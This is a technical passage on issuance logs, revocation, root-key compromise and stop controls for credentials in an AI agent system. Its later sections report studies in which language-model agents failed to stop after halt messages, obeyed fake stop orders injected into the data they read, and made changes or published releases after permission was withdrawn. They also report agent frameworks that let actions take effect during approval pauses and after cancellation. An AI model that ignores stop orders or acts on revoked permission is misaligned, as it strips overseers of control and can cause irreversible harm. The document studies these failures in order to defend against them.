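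Ahmed writes in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* that nobody can issue one of these certificates without it appearing in a public log, but this is true only if verifiers require signatures from outside the certificate authority. A thief with the authority's key can build a private tree containing one forged entry and sign it. Benjamin and colleagues allow applications that don't need public logging to accept the authority's signature alone, so those applications would accept the forgery. A company that adopted the format for its agents would have to make every verifier require the outside signatures.

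If verifiers require signatures from outside witnesses, a thief with a copied key could add a forged entry to the real log and ask the witnesses to sign it. They would sign, because the earlier entries would be unchanged. But when the authority next added an entry, its version of the log would conflict with the thief's, and the witnesses would refuse to sign it. The authority could then no longer issue certificates, which is hard to overlook even if nobody reads the log.

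As of late 2026, the format is in trials. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* page lists version 04, dated 24 May 2026, as a working-group document, not yet a standard. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced Chrome's programme in February. According to Ahmed, Chrome and the network company Cloudflare were by then testing about 1,000 of the new certificates on live connections, each backed by an ordinary certificate, and Google plans a separate list of trusted authorities for the format in 2027.

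Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, has since said it aims for a test service in late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027 (Help Net Security, *Let’s Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale*, 2026). In September Apple committed to the format, with rules on three cosignatures and seven-day validity (Ivezic, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, 2026). Cloudflare plans to issue the certificates from early 2027 through its own authority, and has applied to four of the programmes that decide which authorities software trusts (Zorz, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, 2026). These plans all concern websites. A company can run the same kind of log privately for its agents, but it would be an early user.

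### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log exposes a forgery only if someone reads it. Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website names for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists them all. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly.

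Fina sent the certificates to public CT logs. If it logged the first one when it was issued, as is usual, the entry was public for more than 18 months before anyone reported a problem. Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for 9 to 102 days, and three were still valid when outsiders reported them.

| Time in September 2025 (UTC) | Event |
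|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | Someone posts about a possible unauthorised certificate on the forum Hacker News |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its bug bounty programme and misclassifies it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | It misclassifies a second report |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Its staff notice a report on a public mailing list |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says that it is blocking the certificates |
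| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina has revoked all twelve |

Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, was one of the people who publicly reported the certificates. The certificates were gone less than 20 hours after Cloudflare's staff saw a report.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice them itself, because it operates CT logs and runs a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. But that service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also issues so many certificates for its own names that staff couldn't review all the alerts by hand, so it hadn't switched on alerts for all of its domains.

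Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack, which would also have required intercepting traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up names over encrypted connections don't require proof of logging. If Fina had not logged the certificates, these programs could still have accepted them, and no one could have found them in the logs.

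The example company would also have too many entries for anyone to read, at 960,000 a day. A program can compare each new entry with the company's own approvals and alert staff only to entries that don't match. The company should run this program on separate machines from the issuing service, with an alarm that goes off if the program stops. DigiNotar's daily check found nothing until staff repaired it. The company can also test its monitoring by logging a harmless certificate that nobody approved and timing how long staff take to respond.

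### Comparing signature counts

An intruder who gets signatures from an active HSM, as happened at DigiNotar, can keep the resulting certificates out of the log. Verifiers that require proof of logging will refuse those certificates, but older or badly configured verifiers may accept them.

Some HSMs count how many times each key has signed, so the company can compare that count with the log. Suppose issuing key 3 signs 50 orchestrator certificates and one list of revoked credentials a day. Over 30 days, its counter should rise by 1,530. If it rises by 1,533, staff have three extra signatures to explain. Some may come from tests or failed attempts, so staff need to record those too. The comparison is easiest for the root key because it signs only four certificates and perhaps one revocation list a year.

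The intruder must not be able to reset the counter or change the reading on its way to the auditor. A device that signs its own reading prevents changes in transit. If several HSMs hold the same key, as in a company with a backup site, the auditor has to add up their counts.

Counting signatures doesn't detect a stolen copy of the key, because signatures made with the copy don't change the counter. Counting is also less useful for Merkle Tree Certificates, because one signature covers a whole batch. An intruder could add a forged entry to a batch without raising the count, and the company would have to compare entries with approvals to find it.

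### What to log in an agent system

The log takes up little storage. If each entry takes 500 bytes, the example company's tokens add 480 megabytes a day, or about 175 gigabytes a year. The company can also delete the contents of long-expired entries and keep only the hashes that later proofs need.

Delay is harder to accept. If the log software produces a new tree head every two seconds, as in Benjamin and colleagues' example, a sub-agent waits about a second on average for its token, plus the time the witnesses take. This doesn't matter for a sub-agent that renews early, but it slows down an orchestrator that starts many short-lived helpers for jobs of a few seconds each. The shorter certificates, which rely on tree heads distributed in advance, wouldn't help, because with hourly tree heads most 15-minute tokens would expire before the first tree head that covered them.

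The witnesses become another possible point of failure. If too few of them respond, the company can't issue credentials that its verifiers will accept, and all 10,000 sub-agents stop within 15 minutes. An attacker could cause this by flooding the witnesses with traffic.

A log also discloses business information, because the names and scopes of agents can reveal a company's suppliers or new projects. Nguyen and Husain warn that certificates and logs can expose relationships between organisations, and their design does not fully prevent this. Benjamin and colleagues expect some organisations to keep their logs private. Outside witnesses can still serve a private log, because they need only hashes and consistency proofs, but a mirror would see every entry. With a private log, partner companies depend on the issuer to look for forgeries, even though a partner whose payment service accepts the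 issuer's agents could lose its own money.

Most of these costs come from the sub-agents' tokens, which the company could leave out of the log.

| What the company logs | Entries | Stolen keys whose forgeries the log exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Only certificates signed by the root key | 4 a year | Root key |
| Those and orchestrators' certificates | About 200 a day | Root key and issuing keys |
| Those and sub-agents' tokens | About 960,200 a day | Root key, issuing keys and orchestrators' keys |

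Four log entries a year are enough to expose a stolen root key, because every forgery made with it must start with something the root signs. Verifiers have to require proof of logging for anything the root signs, or the thief could skip the issuing keys and sign a token directly. For the same reason, once the company logs orchestrators' certificates, verifiers have to require this proof for anything an issuing key signs.

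The middle option suits the example company best. Its issuing keys are online and easier to steal than the root, so their certificates should get the same scrutiny, and a year's log would be under 40 megabytes. The orchestrators' certificates last a day, so a few seconds of delay hardly matter. Without the tokens, the log can't be used to detect a thief who has stolen orchestrator 117's key and invents sub-agents, but that thief can act only within the orchestrator's limits and for at most 24 hours. Even logging the tokens might not catch a hijacked orchestrator, because its own software would log the harmful tokens as ordinary ones.

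### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act covers the operation of AI systems and doesn't mention credentials. Providers must build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

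An action log is the natural way to meet this duty. The Act doesn't require a hash chain, a Merkle tree or outside witnesses, nor does it require verifiers to refuse unlogged credentials. Agents that only match invoices with orders would probably not count as high-risk. Even a company that has to comply could do so without keeping any record of the certificates its root key has signed.

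## Revoking credentials, and why a root cannot revoke itself

The example company can find a forged certificate in an issuance log within an hour, but the certificate works until verifiers refuse it. How quickly they refuse it depends on which key the thief has, because each way of withdrawing authority needs a different key or a different person.

### Four ways to withdraw authority

| Measure | Who can do it | What it stops | What keeps working |
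|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The issuer, who sets the date when signing | One credential, on a known date | Anything a thief signs with a later date |
| Revocation | The holder of the key that signed the credential, or of a status key that it authorised | One credential and everything below it | Forgeries elsewhere in the system |
| Issuance freeze | Whoever runs the issuing service | New genuine credentials | Existing credentials, and a thief's copy of the key |
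| Removal of a trust anchor | The administrator of each verifier, or the supplier of its software | Everything under that root | Credentials under other roots |

A freeze takes effect slowly. If the company switches off its four issuing keys at noon, an orchestrator that renewed its certificate at 11:59 can keep working, and keep signing tokens for its sub-agents, until 11:59 the next day. But the company can end a freeze whenever it likes, whereas revocation is meant to be permanent. Under the CA/Browser Forum's web certificate rules (2026), authorities may not list a certificate as suspended, or delete a revoked certificate's entry before the certificate expires. The certificate never changes, so deleting its entry would make it valid again. To restore the holder's access, the authority has to issue a new certificate.

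Revocation notices need signatures too. An issuing key normally signs the list of its own revoked certificates, so a thief with a copy of issuing key 3 can sign a list that omits the forgeries. The company therefore has to use the root key to revoke issuing key 3 itself, but there is no higher key that can revoke the root.

### How verifiers learn of a revocation

A revocation list contains the serial numbers of revoked certificates, its issue date and the date of the next list. *Revocation* (Huston, 2026) examines a list from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt with 1,562 entries, dated 22 April and due for replacement on 1 May. If a certificate were revoked an hour after that list was issued, a verifier using a stored copy could keep accepting the certificate for about nine days.

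An offline root can make this delay much longer, because it may sign its list of revoked issuing certificates only once a year. Web authorities must also publish a new list within 24 hours of a revocation, but a verifier with a valid stored copy may not fetch it. If the company revokes issuing key 3 in March, a document store that keeps January's list until the next one is due may not detect the revocation until the following January. The company can avoid this by making verifiers fetch the list every day, even if their stored copy is still valid.

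With an online status check, the verifier queries the issuer about a single certificate and gets a signed response. DigiNotar's status service returned "good" for the rogue Google certificate because it had no record of that certificate. The CA/Browser Forum now forbids most certificate authorities to return "good" for serial numbers they never assigned. The checks also put a heavy load on the issuer's servers. Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion a month at the start of 2025, according to Huston, and has since closed the service.

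The bigger weakness is that many programs accept a certificate when their status query gets no answer, so an attacker who controls the connection can block the query and use a revoked certificate. A program can instead fail closed, which means refusing an action when it can't confirm the authority for it. But then an outage at the issuer, or an attack on its status service, blocks everyone who relies on that issuer's certificates.

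The credential's holder can fetch the signed answer in advance and send it with the certificate, a method called stapling. The verifier then makes no query, so the issuer doesn't learn who is using which service. The certificate can include a mark that requires the answer, so that a thief can't leave it out. Stapling would suit agents, which already send their credential chain with each request.

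Short-lived credentials make most revocation unnecessary. In 2011, Adam Langley of Google proposed that web certificates should last only a few days, so that an authority could "revoke" one by not renewing it. Huston quotes the proposal with approval. The web is slowly moving that way: the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* limit new certificates to 200 days, falling to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Huston doubts that such cuts help much, since attackers now finish their attacks within hours.

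Finally, a software maker can push revocations to verifiers. Google collects certificate authorities' revocation lists and sends Chrome a selection of the entries. Huston once counted only 1,081 certificates in that selection. Mozilla's CRLite instead compresses the full revocation data, which in one test shrank from 6.7 gigabytes to 1.3 megabytes.

| Method | Longest delay after revocation | When the network fails |
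|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the stored list lapses | The verifier uses its stored list, then accepts or refuses according to its settings |
| Online status check | Until a stored answer lapses, up to 10 days under the web rules | Many programs accept the certificate |
| Stapled answer | The same | The holder can use its last answer until that lapses |
| Short-lived credential | Its remaining lifetime, at most 15 minutes for a sub-agent's token | Genuine agents stop when they can't renew |
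| Pushed list | Until the next push arrives | The verifier keeps its old list |

### Deadlines for web certificates

The CA/Browser Forum sets these deadlines in a text that it put out for review in September 2026.

| What the authority learns | Deadline for revocation |
|---|---|
| Someone has compromised a website's private key | 24 hours |
| The authority's check of who controls the domain was unreliable | 24 hours |
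| Someone has misused the certificate, or it contains an error | 5 days, preferably 24 hours |
| Someone has compromised an issuing key | 7 days |
| Someone has compromised a root key | None |

Short-lived certificates, as the rules define them, are exempt. Anyone may report a problem, and the authority must be able to receive reports at any hour and investigate them within 24 hours.

The deadline for revoking an issuing key is longer than the one for a single website's certificate, although a compromised issuing key can do far more damage. This is probably because revoking an issuing key disables every certificate below it, and their owners need time to get new ones. The rules set no deadline for a root because an authority can't revoke its own root in the ordinary sense, so browser makers have to remove it.

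Authorities must also have a plan for revoking many certificates at once. Since December 2025, they have had to state publicly that they maintain this plan and test it every year without revoking live certificates. The plan must set measurable thresholds for starting a mass revocation and target times for replacing certificates.

These deadlines are too slow for agents. A sub-agent's token lasts 15 minutes, so it would expire long before a 24-hour deadline. If someone stole issuing key 3, a seven-day deadline would give the thief a week to impersonate 50 orchestrators.

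### A root's message against itself

Suppose the document store receives the message "Do not trust this key", correctly signed with the company's root key. If the message is true, the store shouldn't trust what the key signs, and that seems to include the message.

The puzzle goes away if the store treats the signature only as proof that someone able to use the root key signed the message.

1. If the owner signed it after a theft, or to retire the key, verifiers should stop accepting the key.
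2. If a thief signed it, someone other than the owner can use the key, so verifiers should also stop accepting it.
3. An owner whose key is safe and still in use has no reason to sign it.

The store can therefore obey the message without knowing who sent it. The third step can fail if someone tricks the signers or the owner makes a mistake. Genuine agents then stop unnecessarily, but nobody gains any authority. This assumes the company has no weaker fallback. If its staff switch agents to static API keys whenever certificates fail, a thief could send the message to force that switch.

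In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest proposed a "suicide note", a message signed with the key itself, as the standard way to declare a key compromised. The email encryption program PGP already had one. Rivest suggested that owners sign the note in advance and keep it somewhere safe in case they lose the key. This also saves time with an offline root, because the example company could sign the note when it creates the root and publish it after a theft without bringing the signers together. The note needs protection, but less than the key does, because someone who steals it can stop the company's agents but can't forge any.

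If no note arrives, the store learns almost nothing. A thief who wants to keep forging credentials won't send one, and an owner can't send one about a theft that nobody has noticed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has stolen the key, and that owners discover and announce one theft in ten by a given date. If no note has appeared by then, the chance of theft is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.009

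or 0.9%, barely lower than before.

Rivest proposed that key owners show recent evidence that nobody had reported a problem. An owner would register a key with a "suicide bureau", which would watch for notes and share them with other bureaus. On request, the bureau would sign a "certificate of health" stating that it had received no evidence of loss or compromise since the key was registered. The verifier would decide how recent the certificate had to be, because the verifier bears the risk. In the example company, the payment service might require one from the last five minutes, while the document store might accept one from the previous day.

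A health certificate can't reveal an undetected theft either. It does protect against a blocked note, because an attacker who stops the note from reaching the payment service must still present a fresh certificate, which the bureau will no longer sign. For a root key, verifiers would need to get the bureau's public key from another source, as they do for a log's witnesses.

### Vouchsafe's burn token

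*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) builds a similar note into a system for checking credentials without a network. Each identity contains a hash of its own public key and can sign four kinds of statement. An attestation states a fact, a vouch passes on authority, a revocation withdraws one earlier statement by the same identity, and a burn ends the identity.

A verifier gathers the statements it has and checks their signatures. If it finds a valid burn, it discards everything else the burned identity ever signed, whatever the date. As in Fernandez's protocol, this defeats backdating but also discards all of that identity's genuine statements. The verifier then looks for a chain of vouches leading from a trusted identity to the request.

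A burn can only apply to the identity that signed it, so nobody can burn someone else's identity without its private key. A burn is also irreversible, because otherwise a thief with the key could send a later message to cancel it.

Adding a burn never gives anyone more authority. Burning an identity also discards the revocations it signed, but this cannot restore a vouch it had withdrawn, because an identity can revoke only its own statements, and the burn discards those too.

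Kuri acknowledges that a thief can issue the burn. The owner then loses the identity for good, but the thief can no longer use it with verifiers that have seen the burn. Vouchsafe leaves delivery of burns to each application, and an attacker who controls the network can hold them back. Kuri argues that this only prolongs authority already granted. That is true of hiding the withdrawal of an old vouch, but a thief with a trusted root's key can keep signing new grants, and verifiers that haven't seen the burn will accept them.

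### Why removal needs a channel outside the root

A suicide note works only if verifiers run software that checks for it. Ordinary certificate validation accepts the trust anchor as given and checks only the certificates below it for revocation. The company can add a check for suicide notes to its own verifiers, but it may not be able to add one to a partner's.

The note also can't safely name a successor. Suppose the root signs the message "Do not trust this key, trust key B instead". The document store can stop trusting the old key no matter who sent the message, but it can't safely trust key B, because a thief would name a key of their own. Installing a genuine replacement therefore requires evidence from outside the old root.

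In the DigiNotar case, browser makers supplied this outside channel by removing the root through software updates signed with their own keys. A company usually has a management system that can change the settings on all its verifiers. But if that system proves its identity with a certificate under the same root, a thief with the root key can impersonate it and put the old anchor back.

Removing the root can also cut off the management system that carries out the removal. Once a verifier drops the root, it rejects the management system's certificate, so administrators can't reach the verifier to install the new anchor. To avoid both problems, the company should give the management system a separate key and install the public half on each verifier before any emergency.

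Someone who stole this management key could install a trust anchor of their own, so the key is as dangerous as the root. The company can reduce the risk by creating another key that verifiers accept only for orders to remove an anchor. A thief with the removal key could stop the agents but couldn't make verifiers accept forged credentials. A removal order still has to reach every verifier, and an attacker may be able to block it.

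### Heartbeat credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a design for AI agents that does not depend on a stop message getting through. It addresses the case where an operator shuts down an orchestrator, but its sub-agents keep using their tokens until the tokens expire. In the paper's example, 50 of these "zombie agents" go on changing a company's code for up to an hour.

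Under this scheme, a sub-agent's credential works only with a recent heartbeat, a signal signed by its parent. Each parent signs heartbeats with a separate key, and verifiers store the public half in advance. When the parent creates a sub-agent, it puts a hash of this public key and the sub-agent's name into the credential, which ties the two together.

Time is divided into numbered periods of, for example, ten seconds. In each period, the parent signs a hash of the period's number and its own heartbeat public key, and sends the result, called a heartbeat, to its sub-agents. When a sub-agent makes a request, the verifier sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs the number and the heartbeat together, and the verifier then makes four checks.

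1. The heartbeat's period is recent enough by the verifier's own clock.
2. The parent's heartbeat key signed it.
3. The hash in the credential matches this parent and this sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent's own key signed the random number and the heartbeat.

None of these checks needs a connection to the issuer. To stop all its sub-agents, the operator stops the parent's heartbeats.

Suppose the interval is ten seconds and the document store accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old. Orchestrator 117 signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00, and the operator shuts it down a moment later. The store counts age in whole periods, so it accepts the heartbeat in the period that began at 10:00:00 and the three after it, and refuses it from 10:00:40. If the shutdown comes at 10:00:09 instead, the sub-agents have 31 seconds left. In general, the time Z during which they can still act is

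Z ≤ F + h + ε

where F is the freshness limit, h the interval between heartbeats and ε the largest clock difference between the parent and the verifier. With synchronised clocks, the worst case here is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds.

### What the experiments measured

| Test | Comparison | With heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Longest access after shutdown, ten-second interval | 3,600 seconds with one-hour OAuth tokens, 300 with five-minute certificates | 39.2 seconds, against a limit of 40 |
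| Actions by five sub-agents after their orchestrator stopped | 175 in 44.7 seconds with OAuth, with almost an hour left on the tokens | 48 in 11.9 seconds, then none |
| Actions by a revoked agent told to ignore login errors | 20 with only a guardrail, a filter on the model's behaviour | None in 10 attempts |
| Shutdown of the top agent in a four-level group of 49 | No comparison | All 48 others stopped within 16 seconds, against a limit of 20 |
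| Use of a stolen sub-agent key and heartbeat | Up to 3,600 seconds with OAuth | Ended 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation |

The last four tests used agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The choice of model hardly affects the result, because the verifier rejects the request whatever the model tries to do. In a separate three-level test, which Deochake counts as a pass, a sub-agent kept access for 8.16 seconds although the limit was 8 seconds.

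Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, calculated by dividing the one-hour token lifetime by 40 seconds. The improvement would be about 22-fold over the example company's 15-minute tokens and 7.5-fold over five-minute certificates. A service that checks every request with the issuer can also refuse a revoked token immediately, as long as the network is working. Heartbeats are most useful to verifiers that can't rely on a connection to the issuer.

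Heartbeats also need fewer signatures than very short-lived tokens. If the example company gave its 10,000 sub-agents 40-second tokens, its orchestrators would have to sign 250 tokens a second. One heartbeat serves all of an orchestrator's sub-agents, so 200 orchestrators each signing a heartbeat every ten seconds would sign 20 a second. The checks added 0.71% to the running time of five test tasks.

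To stop a single sub-agent, the parent is supposed to stop sending it heartbeats. But all sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so an excluded one can get a copy from another and still pass all four checks.

Deochake advises giving tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat limits their use. This creates another risk, because software that reads JSON Web Tokens normally ignores fields it doesn't recognise. A service that had not yet added the heartbeat check would accept a dead orchestrator's sub-agents for up to a day. The company should keep its 15-minute expiry until every verifier enforces heartbeats.

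The design fails closed, so genuine agents also stop if heartbeats don't arrive for about 40 seconds. Losing a few heartbeats has little effect. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, and sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. Clock errors are more dangerous. When a verifier's clock was 30 seconds behind, sub-agents kept access for 70 seconds, and if someone stopped the clock, they could keep it indefinitely.

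### What a thief can do with the heartbeat key

Stopping the heartbeats works only while the operator alone can sign them. A thief with the parent's heartbeat key can keep the signal going after the operator shuts the parent down. Deochake states that verifiers must then receive a network message to drop that key, which is the dependence the design was meant to avoid.

Deochake protects the heartbeat key by keeping it in a secure enclave, but an intruder may be able to use the key without copying it, as happened at DigiNotar. The period numbers are predictable, so the intruder could sign future heartbeats in advance. Deochake measured 0.052 milliseconds per heartbeat on an ordinary computer. At that speed, signing heartbeats for a year, which has about 3.15 million ten-second periods, would take less than three minutes. An enclave would be slower, but it would prevent advance signing only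 if it had a reliable clock and refused to sign for future periods.

The design also assumes that nobody has stolen the root key. If verifiers accept new parents that the root has certified, a thief with the root key can create a parent and sign its heartbeats. The root can't send its own heartbeats, because its key would have to sign every few seconds and so couldn't be kept in a safe.

The company could combine heartbeats with Rivest's certificate of health by using another key to vouch for the root. Every minute, an online approval key that the root has not certified would sign a statement that verifiers should still accept the root. Each verifier would hold the approval key's public half and suspend the trust anchor when the statements stopped. A thief with only the root key couldn't produce these statements, and the approval key alone wouldn't let anyone forge credentials. Deochake's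 experiments don't cover this arrangement. The company would also have to choose a maximum age for the statements. With a limit of one hour, the agents could keep working through an hour's failure of the approval service, but verifiers would go on accepting credentials forged with a stolen root key for about an hour after the company stopped the statements.

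## What has to stop for a halt to be complete

Revocation and heartbeat credentials work by making verifiers refuse a credential. This may not stop an agent's work, because a service that has already accepted part of it may finish that part without checking the credential again.

Suppose sub-agent 8, which pays the example company's suppliers, makes an €8,000 payment in two stages. At 14:00 it reserves the money with the payment service and queues an instruction for a separate program, the payment worker, to complete the transfer. At 14:02 the company halts the sub-agent. The control system confirms the cancellation, an administrator revokes the sub-agent's token, and its process exits. At 14:05 the worker reaches the queued instruction, presents its own valid credential and completes the transfer. The payment service checked the sub-agent's token only at 14:00.

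Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a case like this to show that a confirmed cancellation, a revoked token and a finished process don't together amount to a halt, even if all three reports are true.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

| Meaning | How the company can tell | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ordered a stop | The control system confirms the order | True at 14:02 |
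| The process stopped | The program is no longer running | True at 14:02 |
| The authority ended | Every service refuses actions that rely on it | False, because the reservation still works |
| The effects ended | Nothing more happens, and staff have dealt with what already did | False until the company recovers the money |

A confirmed order is the weakest of these. Zhu and Wang point out that the cancel commands in the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent are only requests. A service can confirm one while the work continues.

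Authority can also outlast the credential that granted it. Zhu and Wang call anything that preserves that authority a carrier, such as a reservation, a queued message, a scheduled job, an automatic retry or a token the agent passed to a helper. Revoking the original token closes only one of these carriers.

Blocking new actions doesn't end the effects of earlier ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It assigns responsibility for reversing effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs. Some actions can be reversed, such as deleting a file that has a backup, but others can't, such as sending an email.

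### Asking the agent to stop

If a stop order reaches the agent as text, the agent stops only if the language model complies. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a standard halt message that a server sends to an agent at work. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini stopped a routine server check in any of 40 trials. In the 20 trials where the message arrived as part of the conversation, the models always acknowledged it but finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same task.

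A further test, using six models and a simulated task, compared sending a halt message with enforcing it. The message alone stopped 28 of 120 runs, or 23%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. When the program around the model ended the run as soon as the message appeared, all 120 runs stopped. Munirathinam notes that this result follows from the design, since the model never gets another turn. Still, the program worked with six real models and raised no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt message. But the program controls only the agent's own loop, so it would not have stopped the queued payment.

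Most of those models date from 2024 and 2025. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They inserted stop orders into recorded agent sessions and let the models check each order's signature before responding. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on a set of programming tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. At those rates, between about 80 and 370 of the example company's 10,200 agents would keep running after a stop order.

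The signature check made a large difference. This table gives the results for the command-line tasks. The last column covers runs without a signature check in which fake stop orders appeared in the data the agent was reading.

| Model | Ignored a real order, with signature check | Ignored a real order, without it | Obeyed a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
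| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't check whether a stop order was genuine, those that obeyed real orders most reliably were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Signing the orders helps agents obey real ones and reject fakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was genuine.

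The two studies used different tasks and messages, so comparing their rates doesn't show whether newer models are more willing to stop. Biyani and colleagues measured decisions more than outcomes. Their benchmark tests gave the model a recorded history and didn't run the commands it issued, so they can't show whether any work continued after the model agreed to stop.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

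Agent frameworks, the software that carries out a model's requests to use tools, have stop controls of their own. An operator can require approval before a sensitive action, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks against four promises that these controls imply:

- No action that the control covers takes effect while an approval is pending.
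- A rejected action never takes effect.
- An action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- Nothing takes effect after the framework reports a cancellation or timeout.

None of the six kept all the promises that applied to it.

| Framework | Acted while approval was pending | Repeated an action on resuming | Acted after cancellation | Acted after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
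| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such control | No result | Yes | Reported the timeout too late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the five frameworks that ask for approval in advance, an action could go through during the pause for approval, too early for a rejection to stop it. CrewAI asks for human review only after a tool has run, and its timeout error appeared only after the overdue action had taken effect. Three of the frameworks cancelled some kinds of tool cleanly but not others.

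Khan ran these tests with small fixed programs rather than AI models, so the failures come from the frameworks. To see whether live models would run into the same failures, Khan then gave four models three LangGraph tasks, chosen because they were likely to expose the problem. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). Of these, 133 were with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. In a separate demonstration, a real web request went out 512 milliseconds before the operator's scripted rejection.

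The 18% is not an estimate for everyday use. On retail and airline tasks from a public benchmark, the pattern behind these leaks didn't occur in 431 turns, although GPT-4o sometimes produced a related, more serious pattern. Khan also found 13 public reports in which users of three of the frameworks said stop controls had failed. The reports confirm that actions are repeated and that cancelled runs continue, but none describes an action taking effect during an approval pause.

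### Agents that act on withdrawn permission

An agent may also carry on because it doesn't know its permission has gone. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had five models work through 18 tasks on test services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many runs had the agent make the change anyway, on services that didn't check whether it was still allowed.

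| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The three newest models nearly always respected a notice. A status tool was much less useful because most models seldom used it after the change, though GPT-5.6 Sol used it then in 34 of 36 runs. The totals for Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of its requests. The tasks were synthetic and each ran only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

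In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed software bugs and published the results. The owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system without notice. When the publishing service didn't check permission, all 12 releases went live. The code passed its tests, so every run would have counted as a success if scored only on the finished task. When the service did check, none went live, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agents then published to a staging area, which they had separate permission to use.

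Better notices can't close the gap completely, because an owner can withdraw permission after the agent last checks. After a root key theft, none of these measures affects the forged agents, because the thief runs them on machines where the company can't cancel a run or end a process. The company can only make its own services and its partners' services refuse the forged agents' requests.

### A fence at each point of effect

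A fence checks actions at the point where they take effect and refuses any that rely on withdrawn authority. Khan and Santos-Grueiro each built a version, with similar main steps.

1. The company finds the commitment point of each action, the last moment at which the service can still withhold it. For the €8,000 payment, this is when the payment service releases the money, five minutes after the reservation.
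2. It puts the fence there, outside the agent's own software, so that a faulty framework or a disobedient model can't skip it.
3. The fence gets the current state of the approval from whoever granted it. The agent can say which approval it is relying on but can't supply the evidence.
4. The fence compares the approval with the exact action, including the payee and the amount. It also checks that the facts behind the approval haven't changed and that nobody has cancelled the task.
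5. The service checks the authority and commits the action in one indivisible step, usually a single database transaction.
6. It records the action, so that a repeated request has no further effect.

In the example, the fence has to trace the payment back to sub-agent 8. The payment worker's own credential is valid at 14:05, so checking only that credential would let the payment through. The reservation and the message therefore need to record whose authority they rely on.

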